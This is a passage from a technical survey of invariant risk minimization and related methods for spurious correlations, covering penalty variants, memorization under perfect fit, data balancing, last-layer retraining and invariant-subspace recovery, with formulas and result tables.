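Yoshida and Slavakis also combine IRMv1 with risk extrapolation, but they extrapolate the penalty instead of the risk. The original penalty averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it, so it is not linear in the data distribution. Giving some environments' penalties negative weights would therefore not correspond to data outside the training range. They square each example's gradient before averaging, which makes the penalty linear. One version of their method uses the largest weighted sum of these penalties, with some negative weights allowed, and another adds the variance of the penalties to their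 sum.

Adding the second constraint changes what the penalty measures. On two-bit Colored MNIST with squared loss, the new penalty for the shape predictor is 0.19 in both environments, whereas IRMv1's is zero. For the colour predictor, the new penalty is 0.18 in one environment and 0.32 in the other, so the difference between environments still shows that the predictor uses colour. A predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty, which limits how large the penalty weight can be.

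Their 2025 controlled test used a regression problem in which the target had five causes and five effects. A parameter $e$ set the standard deviation of both the causes and the noise in the effects. The researchers brought the two training values of $e$ closer together and tuned all methods on data from the training environments. The table gives the mean squared weight on the effects, which should be zero.

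| Training values of $e$ | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Extrapolation helped most in the middle row. When the environments were most similar, every method relied heavily on the effects. Extrapolation therefore makes better use of a small difference between environments but cannot replace a large one. On Colored MNIST, the variance version raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, neither version did better than ERM.

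### Conserving the average output for each label

The IRM constraint fixes the average label for each value of the output. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse this and require the average output for each label to be the same in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}^{e}[f(X)\mid Y]=\mathbb{E}^{e'}[f(X)\mid Y].$$

They call this condition MRI, for mirror-reflected IRM. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}^e[f(X)\,Y]$ be the same in every environment.

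For a linear predictor, this condition is linear in the weights, while IRMv1's is quadratic and can have several separate solutions. In the two-bit problem, the condition holds only if the colour weight is zero, and minimizing the risk then gives $0.8X_1$. Huh and Baidya prove that, except in degenerate cases, MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM, though Huh and Baidya's proof does not need normally distributed features. With fewer environments, MRI-v1 fails in the same way as IRM. In the colour-and-border example, any predictor that gives the two cues equal weight meets the condition.

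Adding the second constraint requires a stronger assumption, that the label and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. IRM's full constraint correctly handles the regression problem in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, but this problem violates the stronger assumption because the variance of $Y$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. For the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$, the average output given $Y$ is $(a/2+b)Y$ in both environments, so the full version of the second constraint excludes none of these predictors and leaves ERM's solution unchanged. The practical version requires $\sigma^2(a+2b)$ to be equal for $\sigma^2=10$ and 20, so $a=-2b$, and the best predictor that satisfies this always outputs zero.

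Huh and Baidya tested MRI-v1 and IRMv1 on images containing coarse and fine stripes, where the orientation of the coarse stripes was the invariant feature and the orientation of the fine stripes was the spurious one. MRI-v1 reached 86% test accuracy, the same as training without the spurious correlation, while IRMv1 reached 77% and ERM 50%. These results used an optimizer that accumulates past violations of the constraint and so does not need a very large penalty weight. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 fell to 52%, but MRI-v1 hardly changed.

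They also ran a version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. With the better optimizer, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 had similar test accuracies of 91% and 90%, but test losses of 0.47 and 0.29, respectively. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because a predictor can use colour without changing the predicted class, as in the two-bit calculation. Neither method improved significantly on ERM on VLCS and Terra Incognita, perhaps because the environments in these datasets overlap too little.

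### Invariance as a game between environments

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep IRM's condition but look for another way to satisfy it. Every environment has its own last layer $w^e$, and the model predicts with the average of these layers. Each $w^e$ is trained to lower the risk in its own environment while the others stay fixed. Training has reached a *Nash equilibrium* when no change to any single $w^e$ would lower the risk in its own environment.

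These equilibria coincide with the predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint, provided that sums and multiples of allowed last layers are also allowed. With $m$ environments, environment $e$ can turn the average into any last layer $w'$ by setting

$$w^e=m\,w'-\sum_{q\ne e}w^q.$$

So if no change to $w^e$ lowers the risk in environment $e$, the average is already the best last layer there. If this holds in every environment, the average satisfies the full IRM constraint. The result covers non-linear last layers and avoids the gap between IRMv1 and IRM, so the predictor behind the two-bit failure is not an equilibrium. But because the condition is equivalent to IRM's, it needs just as many environments as IRM does.

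Finding an equilibrium is difficult because no known algorithm guarantees it for games of this type. Ahuja and colleagues let the environments take turns. They tested one version that also trains a representation and another that feeds the raw input to the last layers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Game, raw input | Game, trained representation |
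|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |

The game's results vary less than IRM's, but they depend on when training stops. Accuracy on the training data oscillates as one environment's layer pushes the model towards colour and the other's pushes it back. On the clothing images, it moves between about 88% and 75%. Ahuja and colleagues stop training when accuracy is low, which is when the output is least correlated with colour, and choose the stopping threshold by looking at the accuracy curve.

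In the version with raw input, these oscillations are unsurprising. The game has no equilibrium on such data because no single predictor on the full input, including colour, is optimal in both environments. The equivalence theorem therefore does not explain why that version succeeds, which is because training stops at a favourable point in the oscillation.

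## Balanced data, retrained last layers and the problem of perfect fit

V-REx, group DRO, gradient matching and IRM all compare how well a model does on different parts of its training data. When a network fits every training example, the differences between those parts almost disappear. Suppose the loss is never negative and the average risk over $m$ environments is $\epsilon$. Then no single risk exceeds $m\epsilon$, so group DRO's worst risk is at most $m\epsilon$ and the variance that V-REx penalizes is at most $m^2\epsilon^2/4$. With two environments and an average risk of 0.001, the variance is at most one in a million. Yoshida and Slavakis proved that the IRMv1 penalty shrinks too. All of these results hold regardless of which features the network uses.

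A large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways that lead to different predictions on new data. Which of these fits it learns depends on the training algorithm and the data, so a remedy has to change one of the two or prevent the perfect fit.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that training favours the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. Memorizing an example means fitting it through accidental details, such as pixel noise, that no other example shares.

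Suppose colour points to the wrong label in 50 of 1,000 training images, and shape, a noisier signal, does so in 160. A model that relies on one of these features has to memorize the images where that feature points to the wrong label.

| Training data | Images to memorize when using colour | Images to memorize when using shape |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 images | 50 | about 160 |
| All 1,000 images, with more weight on the 50 exceptions | 50 | about 160 |
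| 50 exceptions and 50 other images | 50 | about 16 |

On the full data, a model that relies on colour has to memorize fewer images than one that relies on shape. Giving the exceptions extra weight does not change how many images each must memorize, but if most of the ordinary images are discarded, the model that relies on shape has fewer to memorize.

Sagawa and colleagues make this precise for logistic regression with many noise features. When a linear model can separate the data, gradient descent without regularization converges to the direction with the largest margin. This is also the direction of the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. Each memorized example needs its own component in the weights, so memorizing more examples makes the weights larger.

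Their Theorem 1 covers an extreme case in which at most one training example in 2,001 breaks the spurious correlation, the spurious feature is almost free of noise, and the noise features far outnumber the examples. The resulting classifier gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong. With no noise features and unlimited data, reweighted logistic regression gets less than a quarter of that group wrong. Simulations showed the same pattern when 10% of the examples broke the correlation.

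The effect also appears in CelebA, a dataset of photographs, on which Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width with equal total weight on each group. The narrowest network could not fit all its training data and had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The wide networks fitted all the data, and their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. When they instead trained a wide network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data, its worst-group accuracy was 84.9%.

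### Why weights on the examples stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why extra weight has so little effect. Their analysis covers any method that minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, including methods such as group DRO that change the weights during training. For a linear model with squared loss, one step of gradient descent is

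$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight on example $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Every step adds some multiple of each training input to the model's parameters, and the weights $q_i^{(t)}$ affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits every label. Any weighting that reaches a perfect fit from the same starting point therefore ends at the same model as ERM.

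In this example, shape matches the label in all ten training images and colour matches it in nine. Each image also has its own random mark. Colour and the mark are coded as numbers of size 1, and shape as numbers of size 0.316 (the square root of 0.1) because shape is harder to learn. The table shows how much each feature contributes to the output for the correct label when training starts from zero and the target output is 1.

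| Contribution to the output | All ten images, any weights | One matching and one mismatched image |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Colour, when it matches | 0.51 | 0 |
| Colour, when it does not | −0.51 | 0 |
| Mark on a matching training image | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Mark on the mismatched training image | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Total for a new mismatched image | −0.22 | 0.17 |

The model trained on all ten images fits them exactly but misclassifies every new image with a mismatched colour. Giving the tenth image a thousand times more weight makes the model fit it sooner but leads to the same final parameters. Removing eight of the matching images solves the problem. In this linear model, the argument also covers V-REx and IRMv1, because the gradients of their penalties are also combinations of the training inputs. If training with either penalty starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit,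 it therefore reaches the same final parameters.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to linear classification with the logistic loss, where all weightings lead to the same largest-margin direction, and to very wide networks with squared loss. They also show that a weak penalty on the size of the model's parameters does not help. If the regularized wide network still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by on the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$. This agrees with the earlier finding that group DRO needs a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

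The theorems assume that each weight settles at a positive value and that training continues indefinitely, which rules out early stopping. They apply to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, with features that barely change during training. The results may therefore not carry over to an ordinary network that learns new features.

### When a perfect fit rules out invariance

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a broader result that does not depend on the training algorithm. Their data come from two environments:

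$$X\mid Y,e\ \sim\ \mathcal{N}\big(Y(\mu_C+\theta_e\mu_S),\ \sigma^2 I\big),\qquad Y=\pm1.$$

The invariant direction $\mu_C$ is the same in every environment, while $\theta_e$ sets the strength and sign of the spurious direction $\mu_S$. In the first environment, $\theta_1=1$. The theorem concerns linear classifiers and their worst error over all $\theta$ from −1 to 1.

For any sample sizes above 65, there are problems of this type in which the following three statements each hold with at least 99% probability. Some classifier fits the training data perfectly. Every learning rule that returns a perfect fit with a given margin, however small, has a worst-case error of at least 50%. A two-stage method that does not require a perfect fit has a worst-case error as close to zero as desired.

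The proof writes the classifier as a combination of the training inputs, $w=\sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i$. Apart from noise, its overlap with the spurious direction is proportional to

$$\sum_{i\in\text{env. 1}}\beta_i+\theta_2\sum_{i\in\text{env. 2}}\beta_i,$$

and an invariant classifier needs this to be zero. But in high dimensions the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the output for a training example comes almost entirely from its own term. Fitting the example then requires a positive $\beta_i$. If $\theta_2$ is zero or positive, the sum cannot vanish.

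The invariant classifier also fits the training data perfectly in these problems, but with so many dimensions, no rule can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that do.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that most datasets resemble them. It requires the dimension to be far larger than the number of examples and, if the environments are of similar size, may also require the invariant signal to be much weaker than the spurious one. Wald and colleagues expect similar results for non-linear classifiers but do not prove any.

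Their two-stage method trains a separate classifier for each environment on half its data, then uses the other half to choose only the two weights for combining the classifiers. The combination must give the same average output for positive examples in both environments, which is Huh and Baidya's MRI condition for one label. If $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the first classifier points roughly along $\mu_C+\mu_S$ and the second along $\mu_C+0.5\mu_S$. Weights of −0.5 and 1 cancel the spurious part and leave $0.5\mu_C$. This gives the first environment's training examples negative coefficients, which a perfect fit would not allow.

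Wald and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. IRMv1, V-REx and group DRO were clearly more robust than ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, all of them fitted the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy fell to ERM's level, while the two-stage method stayed robust.

### Label noise

Mislabelled examples make memorization a bigger problem, because a model can't use any useful feature to fit them. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, assume an invariant feature that perfectly predicts the true label and a spurious feature that matches it with probability $\gamma$. If a fraction $\eta$ of $n$ labels is wrong, a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more examples than one that relies on the invariant feature.

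With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.95$, the counts without noise are 50 for the spurious feature and 0 for the invariant one. With 25% noise they are 275 and 250, so the invariant feature's advantage falls from 50 examples to 25. This can be enough to make ERM prefer the spurious feature if that feature is simpler and needs smaller weights.

Qiao and Low argue that IRMv1 and V-REx resist memorization because their penalties can reverse the ordinary gradient. For a single example with label 1 and output $\phi$, the IRMv1 gradient is the ERM gradient multiplied by

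$$1+2\lambda\phi\big[\sigma(\phi)+\phi\,\sigma(\phi)(1-\sigma(\phi))-1\big],$$

where $\sigma$ converts the output to a probability. With $\lambda=100$ and $\phi=0.5$ the factor is about −25, so training pushes the output back down. Once $\phi$ exceeds about 1.28, a predicted probability of 78%, the factor is positive again. The penalty is therefore a barrier on the way to a confident fit, and a model that gets past it feels no resistance. The calculation also simplifies IRMv1, which averages the gradient over an environment before squaring it.

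On Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, networks trained with a strong IRMv1 or V-REx penalty had not memorized most of the wrong labels after 20,000 steps, even though full memorization would have made both penalties zero. Group DRO's objective never penalizes memorization, and the method only delayed it, eventually fitting the noise as ERM did.

This resistance did not help on photographs. With 10% label noise on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for ERM, 61.9% for group DRO, 58.8% for IRM and 59.2% for V-REx. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need so few training steps that they memorize little, and that natural environments may differ too little for the penalties to work.

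### Discarding data to balance the groups

If removing examples changes the final model but giving them extra weight does not, the simplest remedy is to discard data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reduced every combination of label and spurious attribute to the size of the smallest one, then trained with ERM. They compared this with group DRO and with sampling the groups equally often from the full data. They tried 50 random settings for each method and compared them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent. Its last dataset, CivilComments, consists of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups.

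| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Equal sampling | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 86.9 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

On three of the four datasets, the balanced subset performs as well as group DRO, within the variation between runs, and each pass over the data takes about an eighth of the time. Group DRO does better on MultiNLI, where only 7% of sentence pairs contain one of the spurious negation words and balancing discards 96% of the data to deal with them. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO can correct such a mild correlation without discarding so much data. Its lead in their results is much larger than the two points that Pezeshki and colleagues later found.

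The theory predicts that without regularization, discarding data will work but reweighting will not. When the researchers allowed only models with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the balanced subset, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing by discarding data helps a largest-margin classifier when the noise produces frequent extreme values.

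All these methods still need group labels for validation. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the balanced subset lost 10.4 points and group DRO lost 14.9. This is hard to avoid because a spurious feature is useful on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for ERM, in which some reliance on the spurious feature can lower the ordinary test loss. Selecting models on ordinary validation data may therefore favour the less robust one.

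### Retraining only the last layer

Discarding 95% of the data leaves little from which to learn what a bird looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, avoid this by using all the data for the features and balanced data only for the last layer. They call the method *deep feature reweighting*:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set.
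2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a held-out set and reduce every group to the size of the smallest.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The group DRO figures come from earlier work. The variants in the last two columns fit the new layer on balanced training data instead of held-out data. The variant in the last column also learns the network's features without any examples from the minority groups.

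| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Held-out data | Training data | Training data, minority groups unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

Retraining only the last layer on held-out data works about as well as group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs group labels only for the held-out set. It takes minutes and has a single setting to tune. In one Waterbirds network, it raised worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

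The last two columns show how memorization interferes with retraining the last layer. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues improved the result by more than eight points by leaving the minority groups out of the data used to learn the network's features. A network gives an image it has memorized different features from those it gives a similar new image, so a last layer fitted to memorized images learns from misleading examples. Fitting the last layer to held-out images avoids this problem.

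A perfect fit is still possible when only the last layer is retrained. On Waterbirds, the new layer has 2,048 inputs and is trained on only about 500 balanced examples. Without the penalty on its weights, worst-group accuracy drops from 92.9% to 87.7%, still far above ERM. Balancing the data seems to account for most of the gain.

### Does ERM already learn the invariant features?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a network trained with ERM usually learns the invariant features well, but that its last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. If so, changing the objective for the whole network, as IRM does, addresses the wrong part of the problem.

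Several experiments support this. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. In a five-class version of Colored MNIST where colour matched the class 95% of the time, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), who found that ERM learned features about as good as group DRO's.

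Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, found something similar for entirely new environments. They trained networks with ERM on several environments, froze the features and fitted a new last layer using labelled data from the test environment. A real test would not allow this, but it shows what the features contain. Accuracy was typically 10 to 15 points above that of the best methods of the time and close to that of a network trained on all the environments from the start.

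On photographs, the claim depends partly on pretraining. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images. With ImageNet features, training only the last layer on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. So on this dataset, most of the useful features come from pretraining. On CelebA, which is much larger, a network without pretraining still reached 85.0%.

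A perfect spurious correlation can also stop ERM from learning a complex invariant feature. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, a new last layer identified the vehicle with no higher accuracy than if the network had been trained on the digits alone (about 61%). When the digit matched in 99% of training images, it identified the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digit.

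Retraining only partly shifted an ImageNet network from using texture to using shape. On images where the two conflict, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% for a network trained from scratch on images with altered textures. These results fit Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that later training rarely repairs a feature that ERM learned poorly.

Even where the claim holds, the balanced data provide the information about which features to trust. As with group DRO, someone has to label the spurious attribute, and any unlabelled spurious attribute remains in the data. In the colour-and-border example, a held-out set balanced by colour would still contain a border that predicts the label, and a new last layer would use it. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that avoids balancing by giving more weight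 to held-out examples with high loss, but those examples may be mislabelled.

### Domain-adjusted regression

Balanced held-out data are not available for an environment that nobody has seen. For this case, Rosenfeld and colleagues keep ERM's features and adjust them separately for each environment. Let $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ be the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$. *Domain-adjusted regression* (DARE) fits a last layer $\beta$ for $k$ classes by solving

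$$\min_\beta\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}X,\,Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf{1}\ \text{ for every } e.$$

DARE multiplies the features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$, which gives them the same spread in every environment. If one camera doubles the contrast of an otherwise stable feature, the best weight on that feature differs between cameras, which violates the IRM constraint. DARE rescales the feature so that one weight suits both. DARE's own constraint requires the model to assign all classes equal probability at each environment's average features, so the model cannot use directions in which these averages differ. For a new environment, DARE uses the average of the adjustments from the training environments.

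Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE has the lowest worst-case risk possible over a restricted set of new environments. They assume that each environment applies its own linear transformation to a shared set of underlying features, and that the relation between these features and the label never changes. DARE needs about as many environments as IRM to identify the best predictor exactly, but under further conditions its excess risk falls gradually as environments are added, rather than only when their number reaches a threshold.

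Colored MNIST violates the assumption, because colour depends on the label to a different degree in each environment. In the two-bit version with equally common labels, both features average zero in each environment, so the constraint excludes nothing. The adjustment also has little effect. With squared loss, the solution gives colour about twice the weight of shape, and the predicted class follows colour, as it does with ERM.

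On image collections, whether DARE or group DRO did better depended on the data. In the hardest test environment of Office-Home, which contains pictures of household and office objects in four styles, DARE reached 55.4% and group DRO 53.1%. In the hardest environment of VLCS, DARE reached 62.5% and group DRO 65.0%. All methods trained only a last layer on the same ERM features. IRM often did better than ERM in this setting, and on DomainNet, the largest collection, it gained about two points on average. ERM with reweighted data gained almost exactly as much, so the invariance penalty may not explain IRM's improvement.

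### Sparse and Bayesian versions of IRM

Other proposals keep IRM's penalty but limit the network's ability to memorize. *RELand* (2023), which uses IRM to predict where landmines lie, describes two such methods. One prunes a trained network to find a smaller network inside it that relies on invariant features. The other, sparse IRM, learns a random mask that lets only some features through. *RELand* itself uses a small model from the start, with a single mask over its inputs.

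Bayesian IRM, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2022, computes the penalty over a distribution of plausible last layers instead of a single fitted one. This reduces the influence on the penalty of any last layer that has adapted to accidental details of the training data.

These methods address memorization, but they still rely on IRM's penalty to identify the spurious features. A mask limits how many features the model uses, and a simple background may take fewer features to represent than an animal's shape. If two environments have the same spurious correlation, neither a mask nor a distribution of last layers can reveal it.

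Yoshida and Slavakis still counted overfitting among IRMv1's main weaknesses in 2025. Grunenwald and colleagues reported large gains for IRMv1 in 2026, but they got them by training only a single linear layer, which leaves far less room for memorization than training a whole network.

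## How many environments are needed, and who defines them

A method that compares environments cannot detect a spurious correlation that is the same in all of them. To be safe, IRM with a linear model needs one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, and most datasets have fewer. Better algorithms can lower this number, but they assume that more of the data stays fixed across environments. Someone also has to define the environments, which many datasets do not record.

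### Removing the directions that vary

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, find the invariant features by direct calculation instead of adding a penalty to training. They use the Gaussian model in which Rosenfeld and colleagues proved IRM's threshold. In that model, the distribution of the invariant features given the label is the same in every environment, so any change in the inputs of one class between environments must come from spurious features.

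Their method *ISR-Mean* has four steps:

1. Average the inputs of the positive examples in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ.
3. Discard those directions and keep the rest.
4. Fit an ordinary classifier to what remains.

In the earlier example, two spurious features have means $(3,1)$ in one environment and $(1,2)$ in the other. Adding an invariant feature with mean 1 makes the averages $(1,3,1)$ and $(1,1,2)$, which differ by $(0,2,-1)$. Discarding that direction leaves the invariant feature, but it also leaves the spurious combination $(0,1,2)$, which satisfies the IRM constraint in this example. The mean of this combination usually differs in a third environment, which allows ISR-Mean to discard it too. ISR-Mean therefore needs as many environments as IRM, although it avoids IRM's difficult optimization.

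*ISR-Cov* compares covariances instead of averages. If the spurious features have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, the difference between the two covariance matrices is zero for the invariant feature and 3 for each spurious one. Two environments are then enough for any number of spurious features.

ISR-Cov also solves the colour-and-border example. Among images with label 1, the variance of colour rises from 0.36 in the first environment to 0.64 in the second, while the variance of the border falls from 0.64 to 0.36. Shape has a variance of 0.75 in both, so ISR-Cov keeps only shape. The number of red cues, which satisfies the IRM constraint, also has the same variance in both environments. But its covariance with the difference between the two cues changes from −0.28 to +0.28, so ISR-Cov discards it.

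A drawback of subspace recovery is that it relies on an assumption IRM does not make. It requires the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment for a given label, while IRM requires the average label to stay the same for given invariant features. Suppose a disease affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers everywhere, and smokers make up 20% of the people at one hospital and 50% at another. Smoking satisfies the IRM constraint. But 71% of the patients with the disease smoke at the first hospital and 91% at the second, so subspace recovery would tend to discard smoking as spurious. ISR-Cov also fails if the spurious features have the same covariance everywhere. One standard synthetic test has this property, and Wang and colleagues had to modify it to test ISR-Cov.

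In simulations with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor with more than five environments, and ISR-Cov did so with two environments when the variances differed. For real data, the researchers applied both methods to the features of trained networks and replaced the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Original training | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
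|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| | Group DRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| | Group DRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| | Group DRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

The gains over ERM are large, but the environments were defined by the values of the spurious attribute, such as water and land backgrounds. The methods therefore used much the same information as group DRO, yet did worse than group DRO when they started from an ERM network. They can work with fewer labels, though. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean reached 73.4% with background labels for only a tenth of the training images.

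*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to more than two classes. Each class has its own averages, so one environment reveals several spurious directions. With $k$ classes and $d_s$ spurious dimensions, the method needs about $d_s/k+1$ environments. For ten classes and 100 spurious dimensions, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The paper's regression version still needs $d_s+1$.

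### Matching features in rounds

*Iterative Feature Matching* also compares covariances, but it assumes instead that the spurious features' covariance in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one drawn independently for that environment. It again assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment.

The algorithm works in rounds, each with a fresh set of environments. In every round it finds the largest set of directions whose covariances, given the label, match across that round's environments, and discards the rest. A set that kept half of the remaining spurious dimensions would have to match many covariances at once, so a few environments are enough to rule it out. Each round removes at least half of the remaining spurious dimensions with high probability. About ten rounds are enough for 1,000 spurious dimensions, and the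 number of environments per round is constant apart from logarithmic factors.

The environments have to be new each time because the spurious directions that remain are the ones that matched across the previous set. The random covariances don't help IRM, which still needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions.

The same paper describes a method that needs only two environments and, like ISR-Cov, subtracts one covariance matrix from the other. The researchers call it "extremely brittle" and too dependent on the data model to recommend. Wang and colleagues are more optimistic, but acknowledge that sampling noise can hide the difference when two environments have similar variances. Their practical version combines results from many pairs of environments.

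Evidence for the iterative algorithm on images is indirect. The researchers added a row of 28 noise pixels to MNIST digits, and the noise predicted the digit in 12 training environments but not at test. Matching features without training them on the labels would not have found useful features here, so they adapted CORAL, an existing method that matches feature distributions while training a classifier. With a three-layer network, ERM and IRM reached 56% accuracy, while CORAL reached 65% when it matched only the last layer and 78% when it matched every layer. Using separate environments for each layer, which the theorem depends on, gave 76%. The researchers chose the settings for all these results by test accuracy.

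### Variety as well as number

Zhou and colleagues measure how much environments differ. For each spurious feature $j$, let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the largest difference between any two environments in the feature's mean when the invariant features equal $x$. The *separation* is

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j\Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\big]}.$$

A large separation is not enough, because it may come from a single feature. Suppose there are two spurious features, each equal to the label times a coefficient plus noise. The table compares two sets of three environments. Its last column gives the smallest eigenvalue of

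$$F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top,$$

where $\mu_e$ holds the coefficients in environment $e$. This eigenvalue measures variation in the direction where the environments differ least.

| Coefficients in the three environments | Separation | Smallest eigenvalue of $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0),\ (1,0),\ (2,0)$ | 2 | 0 |
| $(0,0),\ (1,0),\ (0,1)$ | 1 | 1 |

The first set has twice the separation, but the second feature never changes, so it can't be identified as spurious. The second set reveals both features as spurious. For $F$ to have no zero eigenvalue, there must be at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, which is the same threshold as IRM's. Having no zero eigenvalue is sufficient but not necessary, since fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

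Suppose the environments vary in every direction by an amount comparable to $\gamma$. For $d$ input dimensions, $k$ invariant dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments, the critical number of examples per environment is then

$$n^*\ \propto\ \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

The numerator is the number of parameters that specify a $k$-dimensional subspace. With fewer than $n^*/2$ examples, no method can reliably get close to the invariant subspace, however much computation it uses. With more than $2n^*$, the best achievable error falls steadily. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same, whereas a larger separation reduces the total. Once the environments cover every direction, making them more different helps more than adding similar ones.

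The experiments on image datasets support this less strongly than they seem to, because part of the improvement must come from easier data. When the researchers increased the separation from 0 to 0.8, worst-group accuracy for IRM rose from 61% to 84% on Colored MNIST, and it rose from 74% to 86% in a comparable test on Waterbirds. But ERM improved too, from 54% to 76% on Colored MNIST and from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds. IRM's lead hardly changed on Colored MNIST and shrank on Waterbirds, where the "diverse" setting also had a much weaker spurious correlation.

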